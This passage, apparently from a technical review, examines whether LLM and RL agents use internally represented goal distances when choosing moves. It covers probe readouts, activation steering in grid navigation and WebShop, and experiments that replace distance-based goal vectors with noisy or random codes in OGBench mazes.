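Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation, meaning that the model represents which move is better but doesn't reliably use this to choose. They found a similar gap in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the readout compared the expected reward from clicking on different products. The readout was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44% of cases, while the reverse was true in 8 to 13%.

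In the grids, the readout is right in 98% of states, while the model is wrong in more than a third. This gap is more informative than the lopsided split between states where only the readout is right and states where only the model is right, because the readout's accuracy already limits the second group to at most 2% of states.

Another possible explanation is that the readout computes the distance but the model doesn't. The researchers trained the readout on correct distances from 1,200 maps, while the models had no training on the task. If the activations contain the information needed to compute a distance but no part of the model combines it, the readout will succeed and the model will fail. The gap would then exist because the model never formed a useful representation of the distance, rather than because it failed to use one.

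The labels may also count some reasonable moves as errors. They are based on the assumption that unseen squares are free, although the prompt includes a warning that they may not be. A cautious agent that takes a longer route over known squares is therefore marked wrong. But caution can't explain why an agent shuttles between two squares until its time runs out, so many of the errors must be real.

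*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports the same kind of gap. It gives each state a value, computed as a weighted sum of gpt-oss-20b's activations, and fits the weights so that the chosen move leads to the neighbour with the highest value. In a four-room grid, values fitted to the best moves predicted 96% of those moves in the test data, while values fitted to the agent's own moves predicted only 45% of the agent's moves. However, the best moves were bound to be easier to fit, because they follow one consistent rule and the agent picked its moves partly at random. The values also can't be read as distances, because the method only compares neighbouring squares and the size of a value means nothing by itself.

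Reinforcement learning may narrow this sort of gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that language models often fail to act on what they know. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning reduced the problem in tic-tac-toe and in simple games of choosing between uncertain rewards. An agent that learned its maze by reinforcement learning might therefore show a much smaller gap than the models Luo and colleagues tested.

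#### Two ways to push a decision

To test whether the distances can influence a move, Luo and colleagues edited the activations. They designed each edit to add half a step to the distance for the model's preferred move and subtract half a step from the distance for the readout's preferred move. They multiplied the edit by a strength between 0 and 16 and measured how the relative probability of the two moves changed.

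The simplest edit shifts the activations along the probe's direction, which is the smallest change that makes the probe output the new distances. This edit had little effect, but that doesn't prove that the policy ignores distance, as the earlier example with two units showed.

The researchers therefore learned a second kind of edit from the model's own behaviour, which they call Natural Value Transport. It works like this:

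1. Take a prompt in which the agent has just found an obstacle, and make a copy in which that square is free. Everything else stays the same.
2. Keep the pair if the change alters the distance for at least one other move.
3. Record how the four decoded distances differ between the two prompts, after subtracting their average, and how the activations differ.
4. Over many pairs, fit a linear map that turns a difference in distances into a difference in activations.
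5. To steer, put the desired difference in distances into the map and add the result to the activations.

These edits worked more reliably than edits along the probe's direction, mainly in late layers. Neither random edits nor edits learned from shuffled pairs consistently reproduced the effect, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size.

The controls can't establish that the edit works through distance. When a square changes from free to blocked, the model's activations change to reflect a new wall, some longer distances, and often a different preferred move. The fitted map can pick up all of these changes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that more than value information may change between the two prompts. The edit also works best in late layers, close to the output, as one would expect if it mostly acted on the choice of move.

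Pairs in which the distances change but the best move stays the same would help distinguish between these explanations. If edits learned from such pairs still steered the model, a stored preference for the new move couldn't be the reason. This method can't test whether raising all the distances equally has no effect. It subtracts the average, which removes any change that all four moves share, so the edit would be zero.

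The size of the edits is another reason to doubt that the policy compares distances along this direction. Two squares next to the agent are at most two moves apart, so their distances to the goal can differ by at most 2. In the experiments described next, the edits were sized to produce a shift between the two moves of 12.5 steps for the two Qwen models and 4 steps for gpt-oss-20b. The fitting method shrinks the edits somewhat, which may partly explain these large values, but a policy that compared distances along this direction should still respond to a shift of 2 or 3.

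#### Steering whole runs

Finally, Luo and colleagues combined the readout and the edits while the agents moved through 100 new maps. At each step, the readout identified the best move and the edit pushed the model towards it.

| Model | Maps solved | Runs with a loop | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% to 30% | 85% to 64% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% to 64% | 43% to 38% | 17% |
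| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% to 68% | 41% to 32% | 37% |

In WebShop, the average reward also rose for all three models, most of all for Qwen2.5-32B (from 0.358 to 0.452).

The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is large enough to take seriously. With steering, gpt-oss-20b solved six more of the 100 maps, which could be luck if steering also made it fail on a few maps it had solved before.

The cause of the gains is less clear, because the researchers compared steered runs only with unsteered ones and not with the shuffled and random edits from the previous experiment. An agent stuck between two squares may benefit from almost any disturbance that makes it do something else, and Qwen2.5-7B was stuck at some point in 85% of its unsteered runs.

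If a model's move would have left the grid or hit a known obstacle, the program made the valid move with the highest score instead. If those scores came from the readout, some of the moves were determined by the readout rather than by the model's policy.

Even taken at face value, the results show that the models used little of the available information in their decisions. An agent that always followed the readout would pick a best move, given what it had seen, about 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was steered with that readout at every step and still failed on 70 of the 100 maps.

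## What happens when distance is removed from the goal input

Sakib and colleagues changed the goal vector that agents received throughout training, whereas steering and patching change a network that is already trained. They gave some agents exact distances, corrupted those distances in steps, and finally replaced them with random numbers. If agents relied on the distances in their goal input, success should have fallen as the distances became less accurate.

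The agents learned from recorded runs in OGBench mazes, in which a noisy expert repeatedly travels to random goals (*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, 2026). They controlled a point, a four-legged robot called the ant, or a humanoid. The point is much easier to control. Its actions move it directly in the plane, while the ant's actions set the torques at eight joints (*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, 2026).

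Sakib and colleagues used two learning algorithms, GCIVL and CRL. GCIVL trains a critic with Bellman updates and a reward of −1 per step, then trains an actor to imitate the recorded actions with the highest advantages. CRL, the contrastive method described earlier, trains its actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly while staying close to the recorded ones.

To make the exact goal vectors, a program divided each maze into cells and found the shortest path from each landmark to every cell. Antmaze-large has 736 cells, and its 256 landmarks fell in 186 of them. The learned vectors came from the inner-product critic of Park and colleagues, which is separate from the critic that trains the actor. The actor and its critic received the goal vector joined to the state. The data, networks and training objectives stayed the same.

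| Maze | Algorithm | Success with learned vectors | Success with exact vectors | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9% | 62.7% | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4% | 46.3% | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5% | 68.4% | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2% | 30.0% | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8% | 34.2% | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
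| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8% | 57.4% | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4% | 43.0% | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | CRL | 94.6% | 92.5% | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | CRL | 82.2% | 80.8% | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

In six of the nine comparisons, the two kinds of vector were statistically indistinguishable. Exact distances helped in two of the others and hurt in one. Chance alone would produce fewer than one clear difference in nine comparisons, so some of these three differences are probably real, but they don't consistently favour exact distances.

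Several of the six results are also weak evidence that the vectors work equally well. Each ant-medium figure for CRL comes from two training runs, and the interval for CRL in the large point maze includes a gain of 34 points. The most precise result is for CRL on antmaze-large, where eight runs with each vector are consistent with a gain of at most about 2 points.

### Damaging the distances

Exact vectors might offer no advantage because the learned ones are already good enough. To check this, Sakib and colleagues added noise to the exact distances on antmaze-large, either to every entry or only to the longest quarter of the distances. They drew the noise once, so each goal kept the same vector throughout training.

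With the strongest noise on long distances, the rank correlation between true distances and those recovered by min-plus decoding stayed at 0.997 for the nearest quarter of goals. For the farthest quarter, it fell from 1.00 to −0.41, meaning the order of these goals tended to be reversed. Yet success fell by only 6.4 points for GCIVL and 5.1 for CRL, and both intervals include zero.

In all 16 combinations of noise type, strength and algorithm, success stayed within 7.6 points of the result without noise. More noise didn't reliably reduce success. For example, when the noise was on long distances, GCIVL did worst with the weakest noise. Several intervals extend beyond the preset tolerance of five points, so a modest effect is still possible.

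The noise also destroyed less information than the reversed ranking suggests. Suppose the agent in the 5×5 grid is at (1,3) and the goal is at (5,3), 8 moves away. The landmark (1,2) is 1 move from the agent and 7 from the goal. If noise lowers its entry from 7 to 2, its sum falls to 3, and min-plus decoding returns 3 because it takes the smallest sum. But the landmark (5,1) is 6 moves from the agent and 2 from the goal, so it still gives the correct total of 8. About three quarters of the entries stayed exact, and a trained network could learn to rely on them.

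#### Random numbers instead of distances

A random code avoids this problem. Sakib and colleagues gave every cell in antmaze-large its own list of 256 random numbers and used the lists as goal vectors. Each list identifies the goal's cell but contains no distances.

With GCIVL, agents succeeded 31.9% of the time when given the random code, 30.0% when given exact distances, and 32.2% when given learned vectors. The interval for the difference between the random code and exact distances is −4.9 to 8.8 points. The researchers conclude that these agents extract little more from the goal vector than the goal's identity.

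How the input encodes the goal's identity still matters. With the raw goal as input, GCIVL succeeded 15.7% of the time, about half as often as with the random code. Distance-based goal vectors could therefore outperform raw goals even if the agent doesn't use the distances.

GCIVL's low success rate in this maze also makes it a less sensitive test. Park and colleagues' imitation method, which has no critic, reached 31% on antmaze-large with learned goal vectors, so an agent with a similar success rate may make little use of distance in any form. A low success rate can't explain the results for CRL, which succeeded about 80% of the time and was also hardly affected by noise. But the comparison with a random goal code used only GCIVL.

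### The same code on the state side

Sakib and colleagues then added the random code for the agent's current cell to its state input. This raised GCIVL's success on antmaze-large to about 71%, roughly 40 points higher than with the same code as a goal vector.

However, the two tests have different starting points, because the code was added to raw coordinates for the state but replaced another list of 256 numbers for the goal. The random goal code scored about 16 points higher than the raw goal, so a distinctive code helps on both sides, though much more for the state.

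Using exact distances from the landmarks to the agent's cell as the state code raised success to about 65%. This was lower than with the random code, though the difference could be chance. Adding the strongest noise to every distance raised success further, to about 84%. CRL's success also rose, from 80.8% to 89.9%, when exact distances were used on the state side.

Sakib and colleagues interpret this as positional encoding, which gives the network a long, distinctive description of the agent's position. Exact distances change smoothly from one cell to the next, so neighbouring cells have similar descriptions.

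This could also explain the earlier Lights Out result. Sakib and colleagues cite it as a case where exact distances beat learned ones, but that experiment involved no learned distances. Because the distances described the current board as well as the goal, some or all of the improvement may have come from the state input.

#### Position features

A state code for each cell requires a map of the maze. Sakib and colleagues therefore designed a version that needs only the agent's coordinates, x and y. It adds 256 numbers to the state:

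[ sin(2πB(x,y)), cos(2πB(x,y)) ]

Here B is a fixed random matrix with 128 rows. Each row defines a wave across the maze, and the features, called random Fourier features, are the heights of these waves at the agent's position.

With learned goal vectors, the position features raised GCIVL's success on antmaze-large from 32.2% to 83.9%. They also roughly doubled success in the medium humanoid maze. With raw goals, they raised success on antmaze-large from 15.7% to 71.0%, so learned goal vectors still added 12.9 points over raw goals when both had the position features. That gain could come from distance information or from a more convenient description of the goal's identity. Testing a random goal code alongside the position features would help distinguish between these explanations.

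Doubling the width of the actor's layers made no difference. Rescaling the coordinates to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 reduced success to 7.1%. The features didn't help in the point mazes, where the coordinates already make up much of the state.

The researchers leave open why the features help, and one possibility is that they improve the critic's own distances. In the 5×5 grid with the goal at (5,3), the squares (2,3) and (4,3) are two columns apart, but their distances to the goal are 7 and 1. A network that receives raw coordinates may assign the two squares similar distances, while a distinctive code for each square makes the difference easier to learn. If so, these agents would rely heavily on distance, and the state input would limit how well they could learn it.

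Waves about 8.5 cells long worked better than waves of 2.1 or 0.5 cells, which counts against this explanation because shorter waves separate neighbouring positions more sharply. Giving the features only to the critic, and then only to the actor, would show which network benefits.

### Where exact distances helped

The largest exception in the original comparison is CRL in the medium point maze, where exact distances raised success by 19.5 points. In the large point maze, adding noise to long distances lowered CRL's success at every noise level, from 43.0% to between 14.7% and 31.5%. But the results with noise come from two runs each, the noise-free runs varied widely, and weaker noise did more harm than stronger noise. Sakib and colleagues don't take this as evidence that CRL depends on distance.

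The two results point in the same direction, plausibly because CRL's critic measures how long the recorded behaviour took. Exact vectors would then add information about the length of routes that no single run followed. The ant mazes may show no such benefit because CRL already succeeds there at least 80% of the time.

#### Reading distances through attention

Another exception appeared when the researchers had the networks process the goal vector with cross-attention instead of joining it to the state. Each landmark's entry became a separate token, and the agent's state determined how much weight each token received.

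When both the actor and the critic read exact distances this way, GCIVL's success rate on antmaze-large rose from 30.0% to 63.2%. With learned vectors, the same change raised it only from 32.2% to 36.1%. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that agents can use better goal information if the network has a suitable way to read it.

This limits their conclusion that the quality of the goal vector hardly matters. With cross-attention, exact vectors did 27 points better than learned ones. But the advantage may not come from the distances themselves. Each entry of an exact vector belongs to a particular landmark, which isn't true of a learned vector, so splitting a learned vector into one token per entry may make it hard for the attention mechanism to use. Giving the same mechanism a random code would distinguish between these explanations.

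Sakib and colleagues suggest that cross-attention helps by giving the network another description of the agent's position. In a version where only the actor used it, cross-attention added 23.2 points on its own but 8.9 when the agent already had a state code, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Their suggestion explains why the benefits of cross-attention and the state code overlap, but not why exact vectors gained so much more than learned ones, since the state supplied the position in both cases.

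They also checked whether attention was finding shortest paths, using 4,096 state-goal pairs and two trained agents. As described earlier, attention favoured landmarks near the goal over the landmark that min-plus decoding would select. Routes through the landmark with the most attention averaged 9.0 cells in one agent and 11.8 in the other, compared with 5.4 through the best landmark and 11.3 through a random one. The second agent therefore did no better than chance.

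The agents may instead have used the distances to locate the goal, because the landmarks with the smallest entries are closest to it. The check can't show what the later layers computed from that location.

### What the agents could still learn

The random-code experiment shows that an agent doesn't need distances in its goal input. It doesn't show that the agent's networks compute no distances.

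GCIVL's critic received a reward of −1 per step whichever goal vector it was given. In a fixed maze, a code that identifies the goal's cell is enough for the critic, or a probe, to learn the distance to that cell from every other cell. For antmaze-large, the full table has about 540,000 distances, which Bellman updates could fill in from the recorded runs.

Distance can also influence the actor through training, because GCIVL's critic determines which recorded actions the actor imitates most. Removing distance from the goal vector does not remove this influence.

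Sakib and colleagues measured distances in the goal vectors, not in the trained actors and critics. Converting the critic's values into numbers of steps would show whether agents with random goal codes had learned the maze. If they had, changing the distances inside the critic during training would better test whether the actor's learning depends on those distances.

Another test would be to give the agent goals in cells that were never used as goals in training. An exact vector for one of those cells would resemble the vectors of its neighbours, so the agent might still find it, whereas a random code would be unlike any code the agent had seen. Distances in the goal input could therefore help agents generalise to new goals, even though they add little when the recordings already cover the maze.

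### Gains from distance-based goals

Separating navigation from robot-arm tasks, which include the button puzzles, resolves most of the apparent conflict between these findings and the improvements that Park and colleagues report for their distance-based goal vectors. The table gives average success with raw goals and with distance-based ones.

| Learning method | Eight navigation tasks | Five robot-arm tasks |
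|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 37% to 36% | 30% to 50% |
| CRL | 46% to 46% | 11% to 27% |
| Imitation without a critic | 28% to 31% | 8% to 11% |

With GCIVL and CRL, all of the average gain came from robot-arm tasks. Results on individual navigation tasks varied. With GCIVL, success rose from 16% to 28% on antmaze-large but fell from 47% to 31% when the ant had to dribble a ball to a target.

Sakib and colleagues didn't test damaged or random goal vectors on robot-arm tasks, where exact distances are much harder to compute, so their results don't show whether distance is responsible for the gains on those tasks. The vectors might help by leaving out irrelevant details of the goal, such as the arm's exact pose. When GCIVL had to move a single cube, an encoder that compressed the goal during critic training did as well as Park and colleagues' method (90% compared with 89%). With two cubes it did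 much worse (33% compared with 60%), so compression alone is not enough to match their method.

Basing a goal vector on distance does not guarantee success either. VIP, an older method that also trains its embeddings to reflect temporal distance, averaged 9% across the 13 tasks with GCIVL, while raw goals averaged 34%. In Hyeon and colleagues' three-cube task, raw subgoals scored 23%, compared with 16% for the code learned with the critic.

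#### Methods that build on these vectors

Lei and colleagues' state-dependent goal vectors raised GCIVL's success rate from 28% to 82% in antmaze-large and from 29% to 83% in the medium humanoid maze, but lowered it from 60% to 35% on a task that involves moving two cubes.

More accurate distance information is unlikely to explain the navigation gains, because the method removes part of that information when it normalises the goal vector. Under the inner-product formula, vectors that point the same way but differ in length represent different distances, and normalising erases the length. Versions that can preserve the original vector did slightly worse in the mazes but about 8 points better with two cubes. This is consistent with distance in the goal input mattering more for robot arms than for navigation, though the vector's length may carry other useful information.

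Distances may be more useful for training the actor than for describing its goal. Park and colleagues normally train the actor with a second critic. When they instead used the inner-product critic that produced the goal vectors, success rose from 28% to 58% on antmaze-large but fell on the five other tasks they tried.

Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, develop this use of the inner-product critic. If the value is ψ(s)·φ(g), a move from s to s′ changes it by

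φ(g)·(ψ(s′) − ψ(s))

The goal vector gives the direction in which the state embedding should move. The method predicts how each action will change the state embedding, discounting the next state by γ, and favours actions whose predicted change has a large inner product with φ(g). It succeeded 93% of the time on antmaze-large, compared with 78% for a critic that learned to score actions directly.

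Training the actor in the conventional way, with the same embeddings and planner, lowered average success by 45 percentage points. Removing any one of three other parts of the full method lowered it by about 30 points. Still, the 45-point drop fits the random-code experiment, because a distance-based vector can help little as an input but much more in scoring actions.

Other work reports the largest gains for faraway goals. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) compares its method with five others on six OGBench tasks. For goals 25 recorded steps ahead, the new method succeeded 45.9% of the time and the others 43 to 45%. At 100 steps, the new method succeeded 18.9% of the time and the others 8 to 11%. A better representation of long distances could produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of representing distance from the effects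 of the rest of the method, and the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs.

Sakib and colleagues' study dates from September 2026, and no direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet. Its results for learned goal vectors are close to those Park and colleagues published. Lei and colleagues reached 33% on antmaze-large using learned vectors with a plain form of cross-attention, close to the 36% in Sakib and colleagues' study. The results with exact distances and random codes come from a single group, with two to eight training runs per setting.
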